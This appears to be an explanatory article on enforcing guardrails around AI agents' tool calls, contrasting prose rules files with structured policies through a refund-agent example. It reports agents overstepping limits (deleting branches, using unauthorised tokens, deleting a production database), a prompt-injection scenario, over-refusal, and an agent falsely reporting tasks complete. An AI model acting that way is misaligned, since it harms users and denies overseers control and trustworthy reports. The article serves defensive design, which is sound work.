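# Guardrails around an AI agent's tool calls: flat rule files and structured policy enforcement

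## Tool calls, policies and enforcement points

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a database or a payment service. The model only produces text. A tool call is its request to run a named tool with given arguments, which the software around the model can carry out or decline. A guardrail layer is the set of rules and checks that determines whether to run each call, refuse it, or hold it until a person approves.

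The simplest way to write the rules down is in a flat file, either as a page of instructions for the model to read or as a list of patterns for a program to match. A structured policy in a formal language takes more work but can express more. Which one an agent needs depends on the rules it has to follow.

Take an online shop that runs a customer-support agent with four tools. `verify_customer` checks the identity of the person in the chat, `lookup_orders` retrieves orders, `issue_refund` sends money back, and `send_email` sends a message from the shop's address. The shop's management has six rules for it:

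- **R1.** Refund only the verified customer's own orders.
- **R2.** Refunds above $200 need a manager.
- **R3.** At most $500 in refunds per customer per day.
- **R4.** No refund before the identity check succeeds.
- **R5.** Email customer data only to the customer it concerns.
- **R6.** Offer compensation only if the customer asks.

A new employee could work from this list on the first morning, but a program needs more than the list to enforce it. It has to read one number in the call for R2 and keep a running total for R3, and it would have to understand a conversation for R6.

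### One turn of the agent

Suppose a customer writes that a $240 coffee machine arrived broken and asks for the money back. The shop's software sends the model the conversation so far, along with a description of each tool: its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. After verifying the customer and finding the order, the model answers with a tool call. In the format of Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, part of the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, it would look like this:

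```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_07",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount_usd": 240 }
}
```

At this point, no money has moved. The software reads the name and input, runs the matching function, and returns a result with the same identifier and either the function's output or an error message. The model then processes the result with the rest of the conversation and proposes another call or writes its reply. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this process as a loop that continues as long as the model's responses end in a tool call. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps, so a guardrail built around it works with either company's models with little change.

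A check belongs between receiving the call and running it. The enforcement point is where the software holds the call until it gets a decision from the policy engine, the program that evaluates the call against the rules. The enforcement point can be in the agent's own software, in a separate service between the agent and its tools, or in the tool itself; a later section compares these options. For example, Anthropic's kit for building agents lets a developer register a hook, a function that runs before the tool does. According to Anthropic's documentation, the hook receives the tool's name and arguments and can allow the call, block it or change its arguments.

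Most systems answer a tool call with allow, deny or ask. A denial does not have to end the conversation, because the software can return it to the model as the result of the call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, returns the refusal to the model with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the model and brings in a person. For the $240 refund, a useful denial would include the reason, so that the model can tell the customer that a manager has to look at the case. It should also leave out anything the customer isn't allowed to know, since the model may well repeat it.

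Ask suspends the call until someone answers, and the builder has to decide who should answer. A coding agent's user usually has authority over the files, but the user in the shop's chat is the customer, who cannot approve a $240 refund under R2. That question has to go to a manager through another channel, and the agent needs something sensible to do in the meantime.

A single response can contain several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will. If a customer has already received $200 today and the model proposes two $180 refunds at once, either refund alone would stay within R3's $500 limit, but together they would exceed it. An engine that evaluates both calls before running either will allow both. The model's provider also runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. Anthropic notes that these tools have usually finished executing by the time the application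 sees the call, so a check in the application comes too late.

### One rule in three forms

A flat rule file is a single-level list of rules, without typed fields, links between rules or memory of earlier calls. It comes in two kinds. A prose rules file contains natural-language instructions that the model reads along with everything else; coding agents commonly look for one under a name such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. For R2 it might contain this line:

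> Refunds above $200 need a manager's approval. Do not issue them yourself.

The sentence is clear, and it covers cases its author never listed, such as a customer who splits a $240 request in two. But only the model enforces it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code states that instructions in CLAUDE.md shape what the model attempts but don't change what the software permits. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes a test airline agent that could cancel a flight already flown because the rule against it was only in the prompt.

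The other kind of flat file is a permission list, a set of allow, ask and deny patterns that a program matches against a tool's name and arguments. In Claude Code's settings file, R2 would look roughly like this.

```json
{ "permissions": { "ask": ["mcp__shop__issue_refund"] } }
```

The prefix marks a tool that reaches the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing and connecting tools. The surrounding program enforces the rule regardless of what the model outputs, but the rule is too broad. For MCP tools, a pattern in the settings file can match the name but not the arguments, so every refund now waits for approval, including one for $9. Claude Code does match arguments for its built-in tools, but it compares them as text, using an exact value or a wildcard, which can't naturally express "more than 200". The shop could get around this by offering two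 tools, one for small refunds with the $200 limit in its code and one for large refunds on the ask list. This works well enough, but it moves the comparison from the list into the tool.

A structured policy consists of rules in a formal language over typed facts about the caller, the tool, the arguments and the context, with a stated way of combining them. In an invented notation, R2 becomes:

```
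rule R2
  tool:      issue_refund
  when:      args.amount_usd > 200
  unless:    context.approval.role == manager
             and context.approval.call_id == call.id
  decision:  ask manager

combining:   deny beats ask, ask beats allow
no match:    deny
```

Here `amount_usd` is a number, so the engine can compare it with 200, and a refund of exactly $200 passes. The approval comes from the shop's own records and is tied to this one call, and the model cannot supply it. The combining line matters once there is a second rule. If the order belongs to somebody else, R1 denies the call, while R2 would send it to a manager. Because deny wins, no manager sees a request that nobody could properly grant. The last line means that the policy also needs a rule permitting refunds, because without one the agent could not issue any.

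Even this version lets the customer collect the refund in two halves. Two refunds of $120 each satisfy R2 as the shop wrote it, and R3 would not stop them either. A formal rule enforces only what its author put into it. The prose version is weaker, but it at least gives the model a chance to detect the split.

How a policy is written and how it is enforced are separate choices. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and it classifies the two choices independently. Permissions are expressed in natural language, fixed menus of options, structured rules or, in one system, arbitrary programs. To enforce them, some systems rely on the agent to comply, some have a second model judge each action, and others use ordinary code. Six of the systems let users write permissions in natural language, and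 some of those six still enforce them with deterministic code. A shop manager can therefore keep writing policies in sentences, provided that someone or something turns them into rules a program can evaluate.

### Why an agent makes a bad call

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and they apply to the shop as much as to a programmer's machine.

The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal but goes beyond what anyone authorised to reach it. Anthropic attributes to overeagerness incidents in its internal log where agents deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and attempted to change the structure of a live database. In the shop, an overeager agent might volunteer a $20 refund to an annoyed customer, in violation of R6. Such calls are hard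 to spot because the reasoning behind them looks like good service.

Honest mistakes come from wrong beliefs. The agent may think that a shared resource is a test copy, or that another person's order is the customer's. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A support agent faces a similar problem when a customer who placed two orders on the same day writes "refund my last order".

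Prompt injection is text that someone plants in material the agent reads in order to redirect the agent. The shop's agent reads customers' messages and the notes they add to orders, so anyone with an account can give the model text to read. A hidden instruction to send order histories to an outside address would conflict with R5.

The last case is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model for misalignment before release.

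The cause of a violation often makes no difference to the check itself. Hong and colleagues give an example close to the shop's own rule, a requirement that refunds above $50 get approval, and point out that an attacker or an honest mistake can break it equally well; the rule is worded the same in both cases. The cause does affect which facts the engine can rely on. Suppose the check for R1 compares the order's owner with a `customer_id` that the model fills in. This catches a confused agent that picks the wrong order, but not an injected one, which can supply whichever identifier makes the comparison succeed. If the identifier comes from the completed identity check, the comparison works against both. A builder therefore has to state what the layer is supposed to withstand, yet six of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey define no threat model. Most of the others treat the agent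 itself as the adversary, on the grounds that it is well-meaning but fallible.

### Four principles from older systems

Deciding what a program may do on somebody's behalf is an old problem in computing. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on shared computers, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Three of these, and a fourth principle that grew out of the same thinking, recur throughout the work on agents.

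**Least privilege** means that every program and user operates with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. It limits the damage from an accident and reduces the number of places to look when something goes wrong. The support agent has no tool for editing prices, and its access to the payment service should cover only refunds. The principle also applies to a tool's arguments. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in values the software already knows. In its example, if the customer has already picked an order from a menu, the refund tool should take no order number, and the code should pass it instead. OpenAI recommends this to make tool use more reliable, but it also prevents the model from naming another customer's order, which enforces much of R1 before any rule runs.

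**Complete mediation** requires a check on every access to every object, which for Saltzer and Schroeder included access during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were also wary of systems that save time by reusing an earlier decision, because the authority behind it may have changed. The shop would break the principle if it treated one manager's approval as valid for the rest of the chat. A more common problem is a second route to the same resource. If the support agent also had a shell from which it could reach the payment service, even a flawless check on `issue_refund` would protect very little. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides on coding agents, gives the example of a deny rule on the agent's file-reading tool, which does not govern a shell process that opens the same file.

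Configuration can also create such a gap. Claude Code's agent kit examines a call in six steps: hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules, and a callback function for calls still undecided. If a developer writes the R2 check into the callback but also lists `issue_refund` as an allowed tool, the check never runs because, as Anthropic warns, the allow rule settles the call one step earlier. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that least privilege had become a staple of security practice while complete mediation had failed to thrive.

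**Default deny** means that the layer refuses any call that no rule permits. Saltzer and Schroeder called this fail-safe defaults and credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. They argued that an error or omission in a list of permissions usually makes the system refuse something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas one in a list of prohibitions lets something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Suppose the shop adds a fifth tool that issues store credit, and no one updates the policy. Under default deny the tool fails on its first day, but under a list of forbidden calls it runs without being subject to R2 or R3.

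A list of allowed tools amounts to default deny only if the software blocks calls that are not on the list. Claude Code's "don't ask" mode denies unlisted calls that would otherwise prompt the user. In "bypass permissions" mode, the same list restricts almost nothing, so shell commands run even if the developer has allowed only file reading.

Default deny refuses a call that the engine has evaluated and found no permission for. A layer **fails closed** if it also refuses calls when the engine crashes, times out or cannot get the facts it needs, and it fails open if it lets them run. Saltzer and Schroeder came close to this idea when they applied fail-safe defaults to a mechanism's internal workings as well as its outward behaviour, and Michael and Roesner list failing closed beside least privilege among the established principles of permission systems. Failing closed can block legitimate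 calls. Under R3, the engine has to query the payment records to total a customer's refunds for the day, so when that database is down, a layer that fails closed refuses every refund in the shop, nearly all of them legitimate. A layer can instead refer the calls it cannot decide to a person, as Claude Code does when it asks for approval of shell commands that it cannot fully parse.

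## What prose rules files do to an agent's behaviour

A prose rules file reaches the model as text. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and it can now read a repository's AGENTS.md files instead. A company can also install a central CLAUDE.md on its developers' machines. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* explains that individual settings cannot exclude this central file. Installing it guarantees that the model receives the rules, though the model may still break them.

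The shop's agent has no repository, so the shop's software would place the six rules before the conversation in each request. The rule about refunds above $200 would then be part of the same text as the tool descriptions, the order history and the customer's complaint. All of this text influences what the model writes next, and a clear rule makes a $240 call to `issue_refund` less likely. If the model writes the call anyway, the software runs it, because no program checks the call against the rule.

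A builder therefore needs to know how much less likely a rule makes the forbidden call. The evidence comes almost entirely from coding agents, and the effect varies a great deal with the rule.

### How often agents follow the file

Agents follow some instructions nearly every time. In an experiment from *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), agents extended a program whose existing parts all broke the convention the researchers wanted, such as a particular format for identifiers. The agents adopted the convention in all 60 runs with the rule in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and in none of the runs without it.

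*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 438 tasks from real Python projects and found that they also followed the files when choosing tools. The agents used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Neither developers' own files nor model-generated ones significantly changed the share of tasks solved, but the generated files raised costs by 20% or more because the agents ran more tests and read more files. An earlier version of the paper reported that success fell, and some later work still cites it for that.

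Compliance was much lower for a rule that applied repeatedly. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, and counted the functions that had it. No functions had the comment without the rule, compared with 60% to 68% with the rule in the main experiments, which used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model. Adding the comment takes no skill, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the omissions. Even in the roughly one-tenth of runs where the agent explicitly acknowledged the instruction, 28% of the functions lacked the comment.

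The rate also depended on the task and the model. It ranged from 45% when the agent reworked an existing sidebar to 84% when it built a button. With the same file, Opus 4.6 complied less often than Sonnet 4.6 (55% against 68%), although it was the more capable model. Opus 4.7 reached 82%, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code, which may explain part of the increase.

These percentages don't carry over to refunds. A model may well take a limit on money more seriously than a comment, and McMillan makes no claim about more demanding rules. But the runs show that an agent can restate a rule and then skip it, so the support agent's promise to respect the $200 limit is weak evidence that it will.

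### Length, long sessions and compaction

McMillan padded a rules file from 25 lines to 500 and found no detectable effect on compliance. Compliance was 60% with the shortest file and 64% with the longest, and the data favoured "no effect" by about ten to one. Moving the rule within the file or adding more files made no detectable difference either, though the experiment could have missed effects smaller than about six percentage points. These results may not apply to files of several thousand lines, which some repositories have. The usual advice is nevertheless to keep the file short, and Anthropic tells users that Claude follows specific, concise instructions more consistently.

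The amount of work in a session mattered more. Each additional function the agent wrote was associated with about 5.6% lower odds of compliance. At that rate, an agent that complied two times in three at the start would comply about 53% of the time ten functions later. The effect varied widely between tasks. When the agent built an analytics page, the share of functions in the page's components that had the comment fell from 98% among the first three to 14% from the sixteenth onward. Another task showed no overall decline. McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data and had not set out to test for it, so the finding needs replication. Gradual forgetting also doesn't fully explain it, because in runs with any omission, the first typically came at the fourth function.

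A long conversation can also outgrow the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. The software then replaces older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. A rule that remains only in the summary can lose its exception or its number. Claude Code reinserts its always-loaded rules after compaction, according to Anthropic, but an instruction that someone gave during the conversation still depends on the summary. McMillan's sessions each answered a single prompt, so they don't show how compaction affects compliance. The shop can avoid part of the problem by sending the full text of its rules with every request.

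### Which rules to write, and when to load them

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether rules files help an agent finish its task in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (2026). They collected 679 files containing 25,532 rules from GitHub. Nearly two thirds of the rules were facts about the particular project, and only 3% concerned safety. They then ran Claude Code with different files on 58 bug-fixing tasks, chosen because the agent solved them on some attempts and failed on others. It solved 50% with no file and 63.8% with a hand-written set of best practices. Random rules files from GitHub did exactly as well as the hand-written set, and rules for the wrong kind of software did about as well as rules for the right kind. The researchers suspect that having instructions makes the model work more carefully, largely regardless of their content.

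The evidence for this gain is weak. No single file beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin, so the researchers rely on the fact that all seven files scored higher than it. But they compared all seven with the same baseline run, and an unusually low score on that run would make every file look helpful. In their second experiment on the same tasks, the agent solved 60.3% without any rules and between 59% and 67% with up to 50 rules.

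The paper's title comes from a further test, in which Zhang and colleagues removed one rule at a time from a set of 18. Three removals lowered the success rate by more than five points, and all three rules were prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code". Four removals raised it by more than five points, and all four rules were instructions to do something, such as follow the existing code style. The researchers advise people to write prohibitions.

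The evidence for that advice is weak. The pattern disappears if the threshold is ten points instead of five. The rule against installing new dependencies was one of the three helpful prohibitions, yet the agent failed four of 17 tasks that it normally solved when it was given only that rule. The experiment also counted solved tasks and did not check whether the agent obeyed each rule, so it gives the shop no reason to expect that "do not issue refunds above $200" will be followed more reliably than "send refunds above $200 to a manager".

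Most files give the model every rule every time. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, load only the rules that fit the work at hand. They condensed 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 rules, each with a trigger, a forbidden action, any exceptions, a safe alternative and the stage at which it applies. In that form, R2 might look like this:

> Do not call `issue_refund` for more than $200 unless the shop's records show a manager's approval for this refund. Without that approval, pass the case to a manager and tell the customer.

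Before using a tool, the model identifies the type of task and reads the matching group of rules. Dai and Wang tested this on 100 tasks, each with one step designed to provoke a mistake, and ran every task three times with and without the rules. With the rules, the share of runs with an abnormal action, such as an unsafe command or an invented result, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share that succeeded rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

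That is a large improvement for a system that only adds text to the context, but more than a quarter of the runs still went wrong. The main drawback was that the agent refused too much legitimate work. Dai and Wang compared their system only with an agent that had no such rules, so it's also unclear whether selecting rules works better than loading all 15. With selection, a model that mistakes a refund request for a routine order query may never read R2. Claude Code can tie rules to file paths instead, which leaves less of the selection to the model.

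### When two rules clash

McMillan also gave the agent contradictory instructions. CLAUDE.md required the `// @tracked` comment inside each function, and AGENTS.md forbade such comments. Compliance barely changed, at 63.7% without the conflict and 64.1% with it. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) reports an unplanned conflict in which one agent lost a third of its score.

Dhuri wrote a 278-word rules file and gave it to four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Claude Code worked on 20 small web applications, and the others worked on essentially the first 12 of those. Each application came with a three-step task and a set of tests hidden from the agent. The experiment compared three conditions: no file, the rules file, and a neutral file of about the same length with no checkable rules.

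One line in the rules file said that the program must require a unique key for any request a client might send twice, such as a payment, so that a repeated request would not take effect again. Another line told the agent to implement exactly what the task asked and nothing more. Codex CLI wrote code that required the key in places where the task had not mentioned one, and the hidden tests failed because they never sent a key. Its score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, compared with 100% with the neutral file. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

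Codex CLI also gave little sign that anything was wrong. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported the task complete while more than half of the hidden tests failed. The tests it had written passed because they followed its reading of the rules. Dhuri concedes that this reading is defensible, since the file also told agents to choose the strictest interpretation when a requirement was ambiguous. It is unknown how often Codex CLI would make the same choice again, because each agent attempted each combination of application and arm only once. The 11 steps also come from just four applications, where later steps inherited the first mistake.

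The two experiments are compatible, because McMillan observed one simple habit in one company's agent, whereas Dhuri gave the same text to four agents and got two interpretations. Suppose the shop's file also contains the line "Resolve every complaint in a single conversation". For the $240 coffee machine, this line conflicts with R2. One model will hand the case to a manager and another may issue the refund, so the agent's behaviour could change from the first to the second when the shop upgrades its model. In a structured policy, the combining line settles such conflicts. The shop should probably add a sentence to the file that puts the refund limits above the service goals, but the model has to interpret that sentence too.

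### The rules file beside a gate

In the second half of the study, Dhuri tested the file as a security measure. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode each faced four kinds of temptation:

- a service that refused a request, next to an older route marked "do not use" that would have completed the job;
- an expired credential, next to a more powerful token and a documented route for deleting data;
- a planted instruction to send the agent's token to another address;
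- a recommendation to install an invented software package.

For these tasks, the rules file included one extra rule about the boundary being tested. The first three boundaries involved requests to a mock service. These requests passed through a gate, an ordinary program that checked each one against a fixed list, blocked the forbidden ones and logged the attempt. The package boundary had no gate. Only one run added the package, and it used the neutral file. The results for the three service boundaries are below.

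| | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate in front of the service | yes | yes | no |
| Runs in which the agent sent a forbidden request | 3 of 45 | 2 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Runs in which such a request reached the service | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| OpenCode runs in which a found token reached the service | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The agents made forbidden requests in 5 of the 90 runs with the gate, and the gate blocked all 11 requests. OpenCode made all of them, including seven in a single run. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service rejected them in three of those runs.

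The table has no column for the rules file without a gate. Dhuri had planned to run the first two arms both with and without the gate, but an error in his script ran them only with it. The file's own effect on crossings at these three boundaries is therefore untested, and the difference between three attempts and two is far too small to establish it. The neutral arm does not isolate the gate's effect either, because it differs from the other two in both the file and the gate. Dhuri also switched off the vendors' permission prompts, so the agents had less protection than they normally ship with.

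The last row of the table is the study's best evidence that the rules file changed what an agent did. When the powerful token was available, OpenCode used it in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. The rules file prohibited using any credential that agents had not been given for the task, and with it the token never reached the service, although in one run OpenCode tried an administrator's token on the deletion route and the gate blocked it. In the five runs without a file, the gate had let the token through every time, because its list covered forbidden routes and OpenCode was using the token on permitted ones. The general rule may therefore have prevented a use of the token that the gate's list did not cover, but five runs per arm are too few to settle the matter, as Dhuri acknowledges.

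### What to leave in prose

This breadth is the main reason to keep a prose file alongside an enforced policy. R6 requires that the customer has asked for compensation, which depends on the meaning of a conversation and would be hard for the shop to check by comparing fields. A line such as "do not split a refund to stay under the limit" covers a trick that the formal version of R2 misses. The file can also explain what a rule is for, which helps the model choose sensibly in unforeseen cases.

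Rules that a program enforces belong in the file as well. A model that has read R2 can tell the customer straight away that a manager must approve the $240 refund, instead of first proposing the call and having it denied. But the shop then has to maintain two copies of the rule, and the prose copy can go out of date unnoticed. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026), as Dhuri summarises it, found that Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an outdated file in about 90% of their choices. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) attributes such errors to agents treating their documentation as the truth about a project. If the shop raises the limit to $300 in its policy but doesn't update the file, the agent will probably keep sending $250 refunds to a manager, and the guardrail will log no denials that might alert anyone.

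## Sorting written rules by what can enforce them

To turn a rule in the prose file into an enforced policy, the shop first has to know what a program would check. This varies by rule, so it makes sense to sort the whole list before choosing software.

A builder can begin by identifying the action each rule restricts, the target of that action, the condition that makes it wrong, and the person who can approve it. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) compares the same four elements to judge whether a control fully covers a written rule. In R2, the action is a refund, the target is any order, the condition is an amount above $200, and the approver is a manager.

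The builder then checks whether the enforcement point has access to each element. A call to `issue_refund` doesn't contain the order's owner or the customer's total for the day, but the engine can look those up in the shop's records. If a customer writes "and what are you going to do about it?", neither the call nor the records show whether the customer was asking for compensation.

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, sorts a similar list for a purchasing agent, and also asks what record each decision leaves and who is responsible for the rule. He rates a rule that purchases above €5,000 need human approval as highly enforceable, because the amount is available to the software before the purchase and the rule needs little interpretation. He gives a low rating to a requirement that the ranking of suppliers stay fair and open to challenge, and assigns it to the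 design of the ranking, regular audits and human review. He has not yet tested the method on a deployed agent.

### The shop's six rules

| Rule | What the check must establish | Where the facts come from | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | The order belongs to the verified customer | Order database, completed identity check | Argument check |
| R2 | The amount is at most $200, or a manager has approved this refund | The call, approval records | Approval |
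| R3 | Today's refunds plus this one come to at most $500 | Payment records, the shop's clock | Running total |
| R4 | An identity check succeeded earlier in the chat | Log of earlier calls | Order constraint |
| R5 | Any customer data in the email concerns its recipient | Record of where the text came from | Provenance |
| R6 | The customer asked for compensation | Meaning of the conversation | Judgment |

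R1 and R4 overlap. If the engine takes the customer's identity only from a completed check, a refund attempted before that check has no identity to compare with the order's owner, so R1 should already refuse it. The shop should still write R4 separately, because a guest's order may have no owner on file, and a carelessly written comparison could treat a missing owner and a missing identity as equal.

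R3 needs a separate total for each customer on each day. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses an almost identical cap on transfers and takes the date from a trusted clock, so the model cannot influence it. The shop's management also has to define "day". With calendar days, a customer could receive $500 shortly before midnight and another $500 shortly after.

R5 is the hardest of the rules that code can enforce. The call includes the recipient's address but doesn't show which customer's records the model used to write the message. The shop could avoid most of the need to track this with two argument checks: `lookup_orders` returns only the verified customer's orders, and `send_email` writes only to the address on that customer's account. The agent then has no other customer's orders to leak. But it also can't email a courier about a lost parcel, even if the message contains no customer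 data. As Schneider noted in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original, but it may forbid things the original allows.

Checking tool calls is not enough to enforce R6. A $20 call to `issue_refund` looks the same whether it returns the price of a mug or compensates someone for a late delivery. The agent can also offer compensation in a reply without calling any tool, so a check that can block the payment can't stop the agent from promising it. R6 therefore stays in the prose file, perhaps with a second language model, called a model judge, to review the conversation.

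Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, accepts model-based enforcement for rules that are vague by nature. She considers it a mistake to rely on a prompt for a concrete rule that code could enforce, and calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. She blames it for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything.

### Duties to act later

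Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent must confirm every refund by email. Both the refund and the email are tool calls, so the engine can observe both. But it must allow or block the refund before the email is sent, and a check made at that point can't recover the money later. Ray proves that no check before the call can enforce such a rule without also blocking refunds that the agent would have confirmed.

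Schneider showed that any mechanism that can only watch a program's steps and stop the program can enforce a rule only if every violation is evident after a finite number of steps. It can't enforce "nobody waits forever", because the wait might still end, but it can detect when a wait exceeds a set maximum.

The shop could use a related rule that blocks a new refund until the confirmation email for any earlier one has been sent. The engine can check that, but the last refund in a chat may still go unconfirmed. It would probably be better for the refund tool's own code to send the email, so that sending it no longer depends on the model.

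### How many written rules have a ready-made control

Yan measured how often developers' written security rules have a matching control in Claude Code that requires no added code. In August 2026, he collected CLAUDE.md files from 481 public repositories. A program extracted 4,661 lines and sentences containing words such as "must", "never" or "ask before", and a language model classified 870 of them as security rules. The model then compared each rule with a fixed list of Claude Code's documented controls, such as permission rules and sandbox settings.

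A rule matched a control only if the control covered the whole rule without also blocking many safe actions. For example, "Do not run rails credentials" has a match because a deny rule can block that command. No built-in control reads the contents of a commit, so "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no match.

The model found a match for 144 of the 870 rules, or 16.6%. To check its answers, two security practitioners labelled the same 180 extracted passages without seeing the model's labels or each other's. The sample had 60 passages that weren't about security, 60 security rules without a match, and 60 security rules with one. Yan weighted the results by the actual sizes of these three groups. The practitioners agreed about the control for 111 of the 115 passages that both considered security rules. They agreed less often about whether a passage was a security rule, doing so for 90% of the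 180.

After the disagreements were resolved under the strict standard, the estimate fell to 4.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 6.7%. Only about a third of the model's matches met that standard. One practitioner had also labelled the sample by a looser standard, which accepted a control that could target the right command, path or domain even if it didn't cover the whole rule. The estimate under the looser standard was 14.3%. The choice of standard therefore affects the estimate more than sampling error does.

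The model wrongly credited four kinds of rule with a control:

- **Conditions that a pattern can't express.** For "run npm publish only when cutting a release", a deny rule blocks every publication and an ask rule prompts every time.
- **Content.** A pattern can match the command that commits a file, but it can't find a password inside the file.
- **Meaning or system state.** One rule let a program's backend read a certain field but never write to it, and a rule about file paths can't make that distinction.
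- **Data flow.** One rule allowed only calls to a language model's API to leave the network, which a list of permitted domains doesn't express.

In each case, a developer could add a plausible deny or ask rule and wrongly believe it solved the problem. The wording of the original rule is little help. The model found matches for 23% of rules whose first rule word was "never" and 7% of those where it was "must", but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

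These rates cover only the rules that the program extracted. One practitioner read 50 of the files in full and found 95 security rules, of which the program had caught 63, or 66.3%. The rules it missed included some phrased as plain statements and some split across headings. Nobody knows whether the missed rules have controls as often as the extracted ones. The files also came from a capped search ranked by relevance, and 58% of the repositories with security rules had no stars on GitHub, so the results may not apply to large, established projects.

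A rule without a match may still be enforceable. Yan excluded hooks because they require the developer to write code or rely on a model's judgment. He also didn't examine whether a team enforced its rules elsewhere, such as in automated tests. By the model's estimate, added code could check another 51% of the 870 rules, 21% needed judgment, and 11% depended on information the platform couldn't see. No human checked this breakdown, and Yan warns against treating the 51% as the share of rules that code could enforce.

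He calls CLAUDE.md a write-only channel because a developer who adds a rule gets no sign of whether anything enforces it. He suggests that agent platforms show beside each rule whether it is enforced. Until they do, the shop can keep its own list of which check, if any, enforces each line of the prose file.

### What code can enforce when an agent has a narrow job

Hong and colleagues asked which requirements ordinary code could enforce, whether or not a product already had a control for them. They first needed requirements precise enough to check. Of 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety, 85% had none: 61% gave the agent no security or safety requirements, and 24% gave only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining unsafe. Seven benchmarks had verifiable requirements, and five were unclear. Of the seven, five had rules that applied across tasks, and those five all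 tested agents with a narrow job.

The researchers then analysed three policies, for an airline's customer-service agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. They set aside sentences that only gave information or that the agent's behaviour couldn't satisfy. Code could enforce 93 of the remaining 126 requirements, or 74%, through six mechanisms:

- **API validation** checks a call's arguments before the tool runs, for example that a ticket belongs to the user.
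- **Schema constraints** reject output that doesn't fit the declared format.
- **Temporal logic** restricts the order of calls.
- **Information-flow control** restricts where data can go.
- **User confirmation** has code, and not the model, ask the user before an important action.
- **Response templates** replace the model's wording with a fixed text, such as a cancellation summary.

Only five of the 93 enforceable requirements needed temporal logic or information-flow control, and all five were medical. Simpler mechanisms were enough for the other 95%, and API validation alone covered 81% of the enforceable airline rules. The shop's list is more demanding because R4 constrains the order of calls and R5, as written, requires tracking data.

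The 33 requirements that code couldn't enforce fell into four groups. The first concerned the agent's tone or persona, and the second prohibited invented information. The third prescribed the steps of a conversation, such as asking for the user's details before the trip details. The fourth depended on common sense and included a rule, nearly identical to R6, that the airline agent should not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks.

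The 74% is a rough figure from a small sample. The medical benchmark had no suitable policy, so the researchers had language models generate one. Excluding that policy, code could enforce 59 of 69 requirements, or 86%. Ten of the 34 medical requirements the researchers counted as enforceable needed expert knowledge they lacked, such as the right dosage unit for each drug. But they consider the total conservative, because other mechanisms might cover more requirements.

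### Why 4% and 74% are compatible

Yan counted rules that one product could enforce without any programming, while Hong and colleagues counted rules that someone could write code to enforce. The shop's six rules would score very differently on the two measures, because no built-in control in Claude Code fully covers any of them, but the shop can program checks for R1 to R5.

The agents also differed. An airline agent cancels a flight through a tool that takes a ticket number, so a check has a specific field to compare. A coding agent does much of its work through shell commands and file edits, and its rules often concern what a file contains or why someone is running a command.

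Software can observe most of what coding rules are about. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified 1,361 rules from instruction files in 64 popular projects. Language models assigned the labels, and humans reviewed a sample of 100 statements. Of the rules, 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or output style. Another 38% required inspecting a file's contents, 29% concerned a single event such as a command or network connection, and 16% depended on several events, such as running the tests before a commit.

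Few of these rules contain everything a check needs. Zheng and colleagues found that 74% of the observable rules depended on facts about the project or the current task. "Run the full test suite", for example, doesn't specify which command a program should look for. Only about 22% of all the rules were both observable and complete as written. Yan studied only security rules, so the two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the work is supplying missing facts. For R1, the shop supplies the missing fact by specifying which database field holds the order's owner.

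### Making a vague rule checkable

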